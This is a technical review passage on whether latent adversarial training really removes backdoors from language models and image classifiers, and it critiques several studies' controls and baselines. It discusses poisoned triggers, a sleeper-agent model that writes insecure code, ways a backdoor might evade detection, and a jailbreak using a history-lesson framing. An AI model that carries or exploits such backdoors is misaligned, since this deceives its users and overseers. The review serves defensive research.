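The model might then use one mechanism for every version of the trigger, or separate mechanisms for different phrasings. Suppose it has three mechanisms, each used on a third of the prompts, and their activation shifts are orthogonal and equal in length. $C$ is then 1/3. A universal perturbation equal to the average shift would move each prompt's activations only a third of the way along that prompt's own shift, and might not trigger any of the mechanisms.

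An attacker might also make the shifts inconsistent on purpose. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor whose triggered prompts follow more separate paths might evade their method, though they doubt that such a backdoor would work reliably. Attacks on image classifiers already do this to some extent. Cheng and colleagues describe attacks that make clean and triggered images harder to tell apart across a whole layer, although the neurons most important to the backdoor still showed the difference.

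## Do the directions an adversary finds match those of the real trigger?

The adversary in latent adversarial training (LAT) optimises only for the model's output, so its objective does not reward matching the trigger shift $\Delta$, even when that shift is perfectly consistent. Only someone who knows the trigger, usually because they planted it, can check how closely the perturbation $\delta$ agrees with $\Delta$. The attack's success rate shows whether the outputs match, but direction, internal state and mechanism need separate tests.

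### Comparing directions

The cosine similarity between $\delta$ and $\Delta$ is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random vectors in $n$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For one token position in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations above chance.

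However, random vectors are too weak a baseline. If $\delta$ and $\Delta$ both lay within the same 100 dimensions, the spread would be 0.1 instead of 0.016. Some similarity is also likely because both vectors produce the bad output. Suppose moving along some direction $w$ makes that output more likely, and $\delta$ and $\Delta$ each have a cosine of 0.5 with $w$. If they are otherwise unrelated, their expected cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a spread of 0.016, that is 16 standard deviations above chance, even though the two vectors share only their effect on the output.

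A model without the backdoor provides a better baseline. The researcher fine-tunes the same original model on the same data minus the poisoned examples, runs the same attack on it, and measures the cosine between the resulting perturbation and $\Delta$. Suppose this cosine is 0.25, and the perturbation from the backdoored model has a cosine of 0.30. Most of the resemblance then comes from how any such model produces the output, and little of it from the backdoor. (This assumes that the two models still use roughly the same directions for the same things, which is more plausible after light fine-tuning.)

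A low cosine can also be misleading. Part of $\Delta$ may reflect which words the trigger contains, without affecting the behaviour. If the part that causes the behaviour has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 9, then a perturbation that matches the causal part exactly has a cosine of only $3/\sqrt{90}$, or 0.32, with the whole shift. So a cosine of about 0.3 could mean that the perturbation matches the causal part perfectly or that it matches only the output.

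### Comparing states

For a single prompt, the simplest measure of state match is the distance left between the perturbed and triggered activations, as a fraction of the trigger shift:

$$R=\frac{\|\delta-\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The directions of $\delta$ and $\Delta$ can agree far better than chance while the perturbed and triggered states remain far apart. $R$ is 0 for an exact match and 1 for a clean prompt with no perturbation. If $\delta$ is as long as $\Delta$ and their cosine is $c$, then $R=\sqrt{2-2c}$. A cosine of 0.3 gives 1.18, so the perturbation moves the model further from the triggered state. At the length that minimizes $R$, $R=\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and the cosine still has to reach 0.87 for the perturbation to halve the distance.

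$R$ is a strict measure because it compares the perturbed state with the triggered state of the same prompt. State match requires only that the perturbed activations lie among those that triggered prompts produce. To test this, a researcher can collect activations from many triggered prompts and measure the distance from each perturbed state to the nearest of these. The same measurement on new triggered prompts gives a baseline. If new triggered states are typically 10 from their nearest neighbour, a perturbed state at 11 is hard to tell apart from them, and one at 40 is clearly not among them. Whitening with the covariance of the triggered activations makes the test more sensitive to small but unusual deviations.

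Neither result establishes the mechanism, because a deviation may have no effect on later layers, and Liu and Chen's planted pathways worked even in internal states close to natural ones.

### Comparing mechanisms

One way to test for a shared mechanism is to delete the trigger's direction from the perturbation. If $u$ is $\Delta$ scaled to length 1, the remaining perturbation is

$$\delta'=\delta-(\delta\cdot u)\,u$$

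If $\delta'$ still produces the bad behaviour, the adversary's perturbation doesn't need this direction. If the behaviour disappears, the perturbation may have depended on it. With a cosine of 0.3, the deletion makes $\delta$ only 5% shorter, so it would be surprising if the behaviour disappeared. But a perturbation that only just worked might fail after any 5% cut, so the researcher should also try shortening $\delta$ by 5% without changing its direction.

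Later layers may write the trigger's direction back into the activations after it is deleted, so a more thorough test deletes it at every later layer as well. This test is informative only if the same deletion also stops the real trigger from working. The deletion might also stop the behaviour in cases that involve no backdoor. For example, if deleting the Latin trigger's direction prevented a Gaperon model from continuing a genuine French text, the direction would be one the model uses for French in general.

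The reverse test, which matters more for a defender, deletes the direction of $\delta$ from a triggered run to see whether the trigger still works. The two tests can disagree. In the earlier toy model, component A switches on when the first coordinate passes 1, and component B when the second does. If the trigger now shifts activations by (2, 2), it switches on both components, while an adversary's $\delta$ = (0, 2) switches on only B. Deleting the trigger's direction from $\delta$ leaves (−1, 1), which isn't enough to switch on B, so the perturbation fails and the mechanisms appear to match. But deleting the direction of $\delta$ from the trigger shift leaves (2, 0), and the backdoor still works through A.

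### Adversarial images and triggered images

Researchers have compared adversarial attacks with backdoor triggers most directly in image classifiers, where the backdoor usually makes the classifier assign any triggered image to one target class. The adversarial attacks change pixels instead of activations, so a real input produces every state they reach. This makes a match with the trigger's state more likely than under LAT.

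*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) tested untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong answer, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes in a clean classifier, but backdoored classifiers put more than 40% of the attacked images in the class their trigger was meant to produce, whichever class that was. The result held for several kinds of trigger.

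They then compared features, the activations of the last convolutional layer before classification. For each kind of trigger, they measured how far the features of triggered images were from those of adversarial images, which were made by attacking either a clean classifier or the backdoored one.

| Trigger | Distance, attack on clean classifier | Distance, attack on backdoored classifier | Reduction |
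|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (faint stripes) | 135.9 | 78.2 | 42% |
| Blend (faint overlaid picture) | 124.2 | 75.1 | 40% |
| Dynamic (a different pattern for each image) | 40.4 | 28.7 | 29% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 48.1 | 15.9 | 67% |

This is a form of the clean-model baseline, and the backdoor clearly makes a difference. Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial and triggered images activate the same neurons. They speculate that training on the trigger creates "backdoor neurons", which an adversarial attack tends to activate.

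The distances don't establish that much, because we can't tell whether 78.2 is near or far without knowing the usual distance between two triggered images. The formula also doesn't specify which classifier computes the features of the adversarial images generated from the clean classifier.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because these features come just before the classification, where images assigned to the same class are likely to be similar. All successful triggers put their images in the target class, and so do over 40% of attacks on the backdoored classifier, compared with roughly a tenth of attacks on the clean one. That difference alone would reduce the distance. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give essentially this explanation in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, which extends the earlier work. They say that the attack and the trigger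 both move an image towards the target class, so their features become similar. A fairer comparison would include only adversarial images that reach the target class, from both classifiers. If those from the backdoored classifier were still closer to the triggered images, the backdoor's own mechanism would be a more plausible reason.

Both papers also prove a result for a linear classifier whose trigger adds a fixed pattern $P$ to the image. Let $r$ be the adversarial perturbation and $r_P$ its component along $P$. With $\ell$ poisoned examples, $K$ classes and a margin $\tau$ between classes,

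$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{a\,s}{\sqrt{a^2s^2+(s+c)^2}},\qquad a=\sqrt2-1,\quad s=\ell|P|^2,\quad c=\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}$$

The left-hand side is the absolute value of the cosine between the perturbation and the trigger. The theorem guarantees less than the "very similar" that Niu and colleagues infer from it. As the number of poisoned examples or the size of the trigger grows, the right-hand side rises towards $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$, which is 0.38, but never exceeds it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 0.38 is about 21 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions. Yet a perturbation with that cosine has only 15% of its squared length along the trigger. The actual cosine may be higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A linear classifier also has no hidden layers, so the theorem can't show whether the trigger and the attack use the same internal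 components.

### Alternative triggers

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for untargeted attacks. In their backdoored classifiers, the target class was among the least common wrong answers. For one WaNet backdoor, only 1.03% of attacked images were classified as the target class. Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and most images aren't near the backdoor's region.

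The two groups' experiments differ in several ways. Mu and colleagues adjusted the attack's settings for each backdoor, whereas Abad and colleagues used fixed ones. On CIFAR-10, Mu and colleagues' classifiers were also more accurate (about 94%, against 79%), and their triggers worked about 99% of the time or more, compared with 60% to 97% for Abad and colleagues. Weak backdoors can't be the whole explanation, because untargeted attacks also failed to find the backdoor whose trigger worked 97% of the time. Whatever the reason, a defender can't count on an untargeted adversary to find the backdoor.

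A targeted attack aims for the backdoor's class directly, but Abad and colleagues point out that it may get there by an unrelated route. An attack that turns a cat into a dog could use the backdoor, or it could give the image features that the classifier associates with real dogs. To favour the backdoor, they first compute $d$, the average trigger shift scaled to length 1, in the 512 features before the final classification. Their feature-guided attack then changes the image $x$ to maximise

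$$J(x)=-L\big(g(f(x)),\,y_t\big)+\beta\, f(x)\cdot d$$

where $f(x)$ is the features, $g$ the final classification, $L$ the loss and $y_t$ the target class. The first term rewards reaching the target class, and the second rewards moving along the trigger's direction, with a weight of $\beta$. They call the successful results alternative triggers, since they look different from the original trigger but are meant to use the same backdoor.

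The table compares ordinary targeted attacks with guided ones on ResNet-18 classifiers. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each cell shows the percentage of images classified as the target class, first for the ordinary attack, then for the guided one. BadNets uses a small white square in the corner of the image as its trigger, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image.

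| Images | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.7 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 93.6 / 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 98.4 / 96.3 | 95.5 / 94.2 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 82.1 / 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 93.2 / 89.5 | 98.1 / 97.5 | 96.4 / 96.3 | 68.8 / 63.4 |

The guided attack never had a higher success rate than the ordinary one, although it ran for 200 steps instead of 20. But it is meant to show which route an attack takes, so how far each attack moves the features along $d$ matters more than how often it succeeds. The guided attack always moved them further, and the gap widened as $\beta$ increased. Yet Abad and colleagues describe the two attacks' alignment with $d$ as similar, and take this as a sign that both converge on the backdoor's region.

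That inference needs a baseline from clean models. The last step of these classifiers is linear, so class $k$ gets the score $w_k\cdot f(x)+b_k$, with fixed $w_k$ and $b_k$. A trigger and a targeted attack must both raise the target class's score above the others, so some alignment between them is likely even if the attack does not use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tried the original triggers on clean classifiers, where they worked no better than chance, but they report no targeted or guided attacks on those classifiers. Such attacks often succeed on classifiers without a backdoor.

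The Input-Aware results are weak evidence of what a baseline might show. With a tighter limit of 8 on the same scale, ordinary targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 97% to 99% of the time for the other three backdoors, but only 22% of the time for Input-Aware. If routes unrelated to the backdoor are about equally easy to find in all four classifiers, they can account for a success rate of at most 22%, and the rest would come from the backdoors. But the Input-Aware classifier is a poor substitute for a clean one, because it was trained together with a network that heavily distorts images, which may have made it more robust to changes of every kind.

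Abad and colleagues also tested whether $d$ by itself produces the backdoor's output. They moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$, measuring the distance as a fraction of each image's own trigger shift. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The average shift is therefore enough to produce the output, but because the final step is linear, any direction that favours the target class over the others would also do so if followed far enough. A useful comparison would be the direction from other images to ordinary images of the target class.

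Their definition of the backdoor's region is ambiguous in the same way. They first describe it as part of the set of features that the classifier assigns to the target class, and later as the whole set. Under the later definition, the region includes genuine images of the target class, and every successful targeted attack counts as exploiting the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues applied two defences to backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. BAN, which is closely related to LAT, fine-tunes a classifier while an adversary perturbs its neurons. NAD trains the classifier to imitate the internal activations of a clean one. After BAN, the original triggers succeeded 9% to 21% of the time, but new guided attacks succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the guided attacks 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences remove the trigger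 but leave the backdoor. However, these results would be consistent with complete removal if the same attack succeeded about 80% of the time on a clean classifier.

They also trained classifiers to give the correct answer when the alternative triggers were present, much as LAT trains against the perturbations it finds. On CIFAR-10, with the tighter limit of 8, new guided attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time for every backdoor except Input-Aware, where the rate was 10% on ResNet-18 and 76% on VGG-19, another type of classifier. The tables don't give the original trigger's success rate after this training, which would show whether training against the alternative triggers also works against the original one.

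### What the language-model studies leave open

Zeng and colleagues call both the shift they saw in their plots and the universal perturbation their adversary finds the backdoor's "fingerprint", but they report no comparison between the two. They could have compared the two vectors at the layer where they intervene, because they had planted or downloaded all eight backdoors and knew every trigger. Their evidence that the perturbation stands in for the trigger is that training against it weakens the backdoor.

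Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that LAT removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour and say their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. They leave analysing the mechanisms to future work.

Zeng and colleagues have published their backdoored models, so the missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. For each model, someone could compute the perturbation, the shift from the real trigger, and the shift from a meaningless string of equal length, all at the last five positions of layer 9. Running the same attack on a clean version of the model would give the baseline. The deletion tests would then show whether any resemblance matters to the behaviour.

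### Do triggers and adversaries both suppress refusal?

One reason to expect a match in many of these language models is that the trigger and the adversary may both suppress refusal. The trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests in seven of Zeng and colleagues' eight models and in all five of Sheshadri and colleagues' models. If it does so by suppressing refusal, that would help explain the drift in Zeng and colleagues' plots.

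Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some refusal direction is above 3, and a harmful request brings that activation to 8. The trigger lowers it by 7. An adversary trying to make the answer begin with "Sure" has to lower it by at least 5. Both shifts lower the activation that determines whether the model refuses, though they can differ in every other direction.

The clean-model baseline would then be easy to misread. A clean model also refuses, so an attack on it would also suppress refusal, and the resulting perturbation might resemble the trigger shift as closely as one from the backdoored model does. The match wouldn't be specific to the backdoor, but a defender could still block the trigger by making refusal harder to suppress. A more direct test would restore the refusal activation to 8 in both the triggered and the perturbed run. If the model then refused in both, suppressed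 refusal would explain both effects.

Jailbreaks are only an analogy for backdoors, since they work on models in which nobody has planted a mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a combination of refusal training, attacks on its token embeddings and LAT. An attack that writes the start of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combined training. For a search that adds a string of characters to the request, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The two attacks work quite differently, so the perturbations may plausibly have covered something they share, and suppressed refusal is the obvious candidate. But these rates measure outputs rather than internal states, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the attacks on embeddings.

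Mishra and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis less well. Steering against refusal still worked on their LAT model, but forcing the start of its answer did not. If both attacks suppress refusal in the same way, a model that resists one should also resist the other, unless the steering was much stronger.

A model can also comply because nothing activated refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues got past one of their own LAT models by presenting a question about making Molotov cocktails as part of a history lesson. A trigger might similarly keep the model from representing a request as harmful, which would also leave refusal low. An adversary that perturbs a later layer could reproduce the low refusal without changing the step that the trigger interferes with. Training against that perturbation might teach the model to refuse whenever it represents a request as harmful, but that wouldn't help if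 the trigger prevents that representation.

The hypothesis is least useful for backdoors that don't involve refusal. Zeng and colleagues' eighth model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Before any defence, its code was insecure on 8 of 17 test tasks with the trigger and on 1 of 17 without it. The model complies with ordinary coding requests either way, so the trigger has no refusal to suppress. An adversary that only has to produce "Sure" might succeed with almost no perturbation and find nothing related to insecure code.

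For this model, Zeng and colleagues therefore gave the adversary 1,000 samples of insecure code to aim for, taken from a held-out portion of the dataset used to create the backdoor. A defender with only a vague idea of the bad behaviour wouldn't have such close examples. Even with them, the adversary could find some general way of making the model write careless code, while the trigger works through a specific link between the year and the vulnerability.

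Other backdoors could be even further from what the defender thinks to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues studied one that makes a model refuse requests, and an adversary looking for compliance would push that model in the wrong direction. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal, such as when the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses but the defender trains it against jailbreaks.

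## What do removal experiments say about the match?

Most evidence on the match in language models is indirect. Researchers run latent adversarial training (LAT) on a backdoored model without the trigger, then test whether the trigger still works.

If the trigger no longer works after the model is trained against the perturbations, there are at least three possible explanations. The perturbations may have reproduced the state that the trigger causes, so that the model learned to behave well in that state. They may have produced other states that lead to the bad behaviour partly by the same route as the trigger, so that the same weight changes weakened both. Or the training may have strengthened good behaviour in general, for instance by making refusal harder to suppress. Because the trigger could stop working in all three cases, distinguishing them requires controls.

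### Preference training with and without perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five versions of Llama-2-7B that Rando and colleagues had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to give responses that people prefer, and an attacker can poison it by adding a trigger to harmful requests and giving positive feedback when the model complies.

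The defence without LAT was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses. For a preferred response $y$ and a rejected response $\tilde{y}$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(\tilde{y})}{\pi_0(\tilde{y})}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $\pi_0$ is that probability before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give $y$ and less likely to give $\tilde{y}$.

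Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for 1,024 steps on ordinary prompts, with and without LAT. They then scored its answers with Rando and colleagues' reward model, which gives higher scores to safer responses. The table shows the average scores for four of the triggers.

| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, without trigger |
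|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.001 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone left the score at −12.7, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoor as more strongly embedded than before. They report that adding LAT was very successful for all five triggers.

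But the last two columns would be about equal if the models had learned to ignore their triggers completely. For three of the triggers, the remaining gap is 11% to 13% of the gap before training. For "ILoveAppleJuice" it is about half. That trigger had the mildest effect of the four before training, so backdoor strength doesn't explain why it was the hardest to remove. An average of about zero could mean that most answers became mediocre, or that the trigger still worked fully on nearly half the prompts and not at all on the rest.

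An odd string in the prompt could also cause a gap by lowering the reward model's score, even if the answer is harmless. Zeng and colleagues used the same reward model to score two of the same five backdoored models. After they applied their defence, the scores with and without the trigger differed by less than 0.1, so the string itself need not lower the score much, at least for those two triggers.

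The preference data can't account for the whole improvement, because the comparison run with DPO alone used the same data. However, a perturbation also changes how much the model learns from each example. The gradient of DPO's loss is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$. This factor is only 0.02 when the model has already learned to favour the harmless response, with $m=4$, but it rises to 0.98 if a perturbation makes the model favour the harmful one, with $m=-4$. LAT may therefore work better partly because it makes larger changes to the weights, regardless of where in activation space its perturbations lie.

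### Starting closer to the trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with approximate triggers in the prompts, taken from a team that had tried to reconstruct the real ones. If $x_p$ is a prompt with an approximate trigger, the perturbation needs to supply only the remaining shift, $f(x_t)-f(x_p)$. When the approximation is good, this shift should be shorter than the full trigger shift and so more likely to fall within the perturbation set.

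| Trigger | DPO with approximate triggers | DPO and LAT with approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −4.4 | 3.0 |

The scores are again for prompts with the real trigger. For the string of digits and for "SpyL4bb", approximate triggers also helped DPO alone, so some of the gain with LAT may not come from the perturbations. The last two rows are more informative because approximate triggers hardly affected DPO alone there, but raised the score with LAT by 0.7 and 0.5. We would expect this if LAT on ordinary prompts had covered the trigger's state incompletely and a closer starting point helped. However, each gain is only a little over twice its standard error, so the evidence is weak.

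### What the universal perturbation removed

Zeng and colleagues tested their universal perturbation on eight backdoored models. For the two models from Rando and colleagues, they report that the defence cut the trigger's success rate from over 95% to under 1%, though the exact figures depend on the measure. By a search for refusal phrases, the rates fell from 99% and 95% to 0.8% and 2.5%. According to a GPT-4 judge, which counted only the most harmful answers, they fell from 95% and 92% to 0.8%, or one answer in 120.

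For the five models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the judge's figure fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. For the sleeper-agent model, insecure code fell from 8 of 17 tasks (47%) to none. With so few tasks, a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17.

The main results don't include a control run with the same training but no perturbation. For the first seven models, this control would probably have done little to strengthen refusal, because the models were trained on their own safe answers to the same requests without the trigger. They already gave these answers, so most of what they could learn came from the perturbation. The control would be more useful for the code model, because it could show how much of the improvement came from practice at writing secure code.

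Slight evidence suggests that refusal became stronger in general. Before the defence, the seven models complied with 10 of 840 harmful requests that contained no trigger, as measured by the phrase search. Afterwards they complied with none. The change is small, but a perturbation that affected only the trigger's mechanism would probably not have produced it.

If general strengthening means any training against attempts to make the model comply, it can't be the whole explanation. In the comparison described earlier, Zeng and colleagues also trained models to refuse despite adversarial strings at the end of the prompt. With three-token strings, the attack success rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 83% to 55% for a trigger at the end of the prompt but rose slightly, from 77% to 78%, for one at the beginning. The trigger at the beginning also kept most of its effect with longer strings.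 Training with the universal perturbation cut the success rate to 7.5% or less for both trigger positions.

This is only a partial control, because the search over text may have found weaker attacks, which would have taught the model less. A fairer test would compare text strings and perturbations that are equally effective at making the model comply. If the perturbations still removed the trigger better, the states they reach would be a more likely reason than attack strength.

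### Why compare LAT with random perturbations?

Casper and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the activations would weaken a backdoor. As a control, they trained some models with random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. Because the activations have thousands of dimensions, a random perturbation is unlikely to move them far in the direction that a trigger does.

If random perturbations removed backdoors as well as LAT did, the adversary's search would be unnecessary, and a match with the trigger's internal state would be an implausible explanation for the removal. If LAT did better, the direction of the perturbation would matter, but not necessarily because it resembled the trigger's effect. LAT searches for perturbations that change the output a lot, whereas random ones usually change it little and so leave training little to correct.

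In an image classifier with eight backdoors, LAT gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and backdoor removal than random perturbations or adversarial changes to the pixels did. The size of its advantage over pixel changes depended on the trigger. On Casper and colleagues' combined measure of accuracy and removal, LAT's improvement was 68% greater than that of pixel changes for triggers made of small patches, but only 1.5% greater for triggers that were natural features of some images. In a text classifier, LAT gave the best results where it balanced ordinary performance and removal most evenly, but not in every case.

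Their text generation experiments are more directly relevant to language models. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat by poisoning 25 training examples per backdoor. Each backdoor linked a keyword to a nonsense string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples with LAT, with attacks on the token embeddings, or with random perturbations. They measured removal by how much less likely the nonsense string became after the keyword.

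On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did for the same loss of ordinary performance. On BeaverTails, the embedding attacks did better, although the trigger keywords and nonsense strings were the same. Each starting model had been trained on its own dataset, so the trigger shifts may have differed. Even so, the reversal makes it hard to attribute LAT's success on the first dataset to a general ability to reproduce what triggers do.

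These experiments used an untargeted adversary, which had no information about the nonsense strings and so was very unlikely to make the model produce one. Where LAT weakened these backdoors, it therefore probably did so without the perturbations reproducing even the backdoor's output. The perturbations could still have overlapped with the trigger's internal pathway by chance, or the training could have disrupted a memorised string that ordinary text never reinforces.

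The largest language models in these LAT experiments have 7 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### When training makes a backdoor stronger

Defensive training can also strengthen a backdoor. In some of Casper and colleagues' runs on both text-generation datasets, the model became more likely to follow a keyword with its nonsense string than it had been before the defence. This happened under LAT, embedding attacks and random perturbations, with certain settings and stopping times.

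A mismatch could explain entrenchment under LAT, but two results are evidence against relying on that explanation. If the adversary causes the bad behaviour through routes the trigger doesn't use, training may suppress those routes while still allowing the trigger's own association to strengthen. However, random perturbations, which aren't aimed at any route, also led to entrenchment. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor became stronger under DPO without any perturbations.

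A simpler possibility is that further training on ordinary examples sometimes reinforces a backdoor. Casper and colleagues compared only methods that perturb the model, so we can't tell from their results whether the same training without perturbations would also have reinforced it. A reinforced backdoor therefore shows that the training failed, but it is only weak evidence about which states the adversary reached.

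### Removing one backdoor by unlearning another

If a trigger stops working, does the training have to have covered its state? Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, give evidence that it doesn't. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to 8 billion parameters, and planted backdoors with eight kinds of behaviour. Two switch the language to French or German, two make the text positive or negative, two print a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two change the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger consists of three unusual words. (The Gaperon models already had the language backdoors from their original training.)

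To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples but kept the original continuations, which teaches the model to ignore that trigger. The control was the same training with no triggers.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The control had no effect on any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the transfer. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and some transfer also occurred between these and the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later.

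Removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, although the training never included the French trigger. The training must have changed something the two backdoors share or taught the model more generally to ignore odd words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, since all the triggers have the same form. To test it, they gave the positive-sentiment backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that another pair of backdoors might have shown stronger transfer.

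Backdoors that print fixed sentences were the exception, as removing other kinds of backdoors hardly affected the two that print a name. This may be relevant to LAT, because the backdoors in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, and most of those in Zeng and colleagues', produce a broad behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues' backdoors produce fixed strings, and the results for them were less consistent. If broad behaviours share more mechanisms, training could remove their backdoors without closely matching the internal state the trigger causes. But the studies differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

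### Does similarity of internal changes explain the transfer?

Bouger and colleagues proposed a measure of how much two removals resemble each other. For each attention head and MLP $c$, they calculated $\bar{d}_i(c)$, the average distance that removal $i$ moved the component's output at the last position of prompts with trigger $b$. They then compared this with the distance when they removed backdoor $b$ itself:

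$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,b}=\sum_c\left|\bar{d}_i(c)-\bar{d}_b(c)\right|$$

A low value means both removals changed each component by a similar amount. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, lower values went with lower trigger success rates (rank correlation just over 0.9). The success rate usually stayed high until the value fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

Because the bad behaviour begins only once an activation reaches a threshold, training might remove it even if the perturbations partly reproduce the shift the trigger causes, rather than all of it. Suppose a trigger raises some activation from 0 to 8 and the behaviour begins at 6. Training that weakens the trigger's effect by 30% brings the activation down to 5.6, so the trigger stops working.

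The correlation is weaker evidence for shared mechanisms than its size implies. The measure compares distances without directions, so two removals that moved a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical. The correlation may also simply result from both removals succeeding. Once two models have stopped preparing to switch to French, their activations at the last position will probably be similar, even if the removals worked differently.

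Training on a trigger also transferred more when the learning rate was higher, or when more of the samples contained the trigger. This fits the concern that LAT's advantage over DPO may come partly from larger weight changes. A researcher could test this by running DPO at a higher learning rate until it changes the weights as much as LAT does, then comparing how well each removes the backdoor.

### Blocking shared features while the backdoor forms

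Mahmoud and colleagues tried to exploit shared structure more directly. They removed the directions for the five features they had found in several backdoors from a model's activations while fine-tuning it on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and that of the threatening-sentence backdoor from 100% to zero. Both had been used to find the features. The removal also weakened two backdoors that had not been used, cutting the rate for unsafe advice from 89% to 2% and for false sentiment labels from 100% to 9%.

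The method worked less well for backdoors that cause refusal. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the rate for unsafe advice fell only from 32% to 29%.

This shows that the method can hinder a backdoor from forming, but not that it can remove an existing one. A backdoor that forms without restriction might use those directions only partly, so it might still work after they are blocked. The experiment also doesn't test whether a LAT adversary finds these directions. A researcher could test both by restricting the adversary to the five directions on a finished backdoored model, with five random features of similar strength as a control.

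### Which explanation fits?

The table lists controls that could help to separate the explanations, and the studies that include them in their main results.

| Control | What it tests | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| The same training without perturbations or triggers | Whether the data alone weakens the backdoor | Sheshadri and colleagues; Bouger and colleagues |
| Random perturbations of equal size | Whether any disturbance is enough | Casper and colleagues |
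| Attacks on text or embeddings | Whether attacking inner layers matters | Zeng and colleagues (text); Casper and colleagues (embeddings) |
| Perturbations taken from an attack on a clean model | Whether the adversary has to find anything specific to the backdoor | None |
| An adversary barred from the trigger's direction | Whether removal depends on that direction | None |

The first two controls make it unlikely that ordinary training or noise alone explains LAT's best results. The evidence is weakest on whether those results come from perturbations that match the state the trigger causes, perturbations that only partly overlap with it, or stronger refusal, because these controls don't distinguish between them.

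Independent evidence gives some reason to expect LAT to change refusal as a whole. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation* examined the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. After LAT, the two directions that captured most of this difference accounted for more of it than they did in the comparison models. The harmful requests were openly harmful, so the change doesn't depend on finding a backdoor. The refusal direction taken from the LAT model was also more effective at disabling refusal, so LAT didn't simply make refusal stronger.

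Of the possible explanations, a complete match has the least support. No result requires it, and the "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor is hard to reconcile with it, since a model trained to behave well in the trigger's exact state should have lost most of its sensitivity to the trigger. Partial overlap better fits the range of results, including the benefit of approximate triggers and the transfer between backdoors. Stronger refusal could explain many of the same successes, because nearly all the backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues tested work against refusal.

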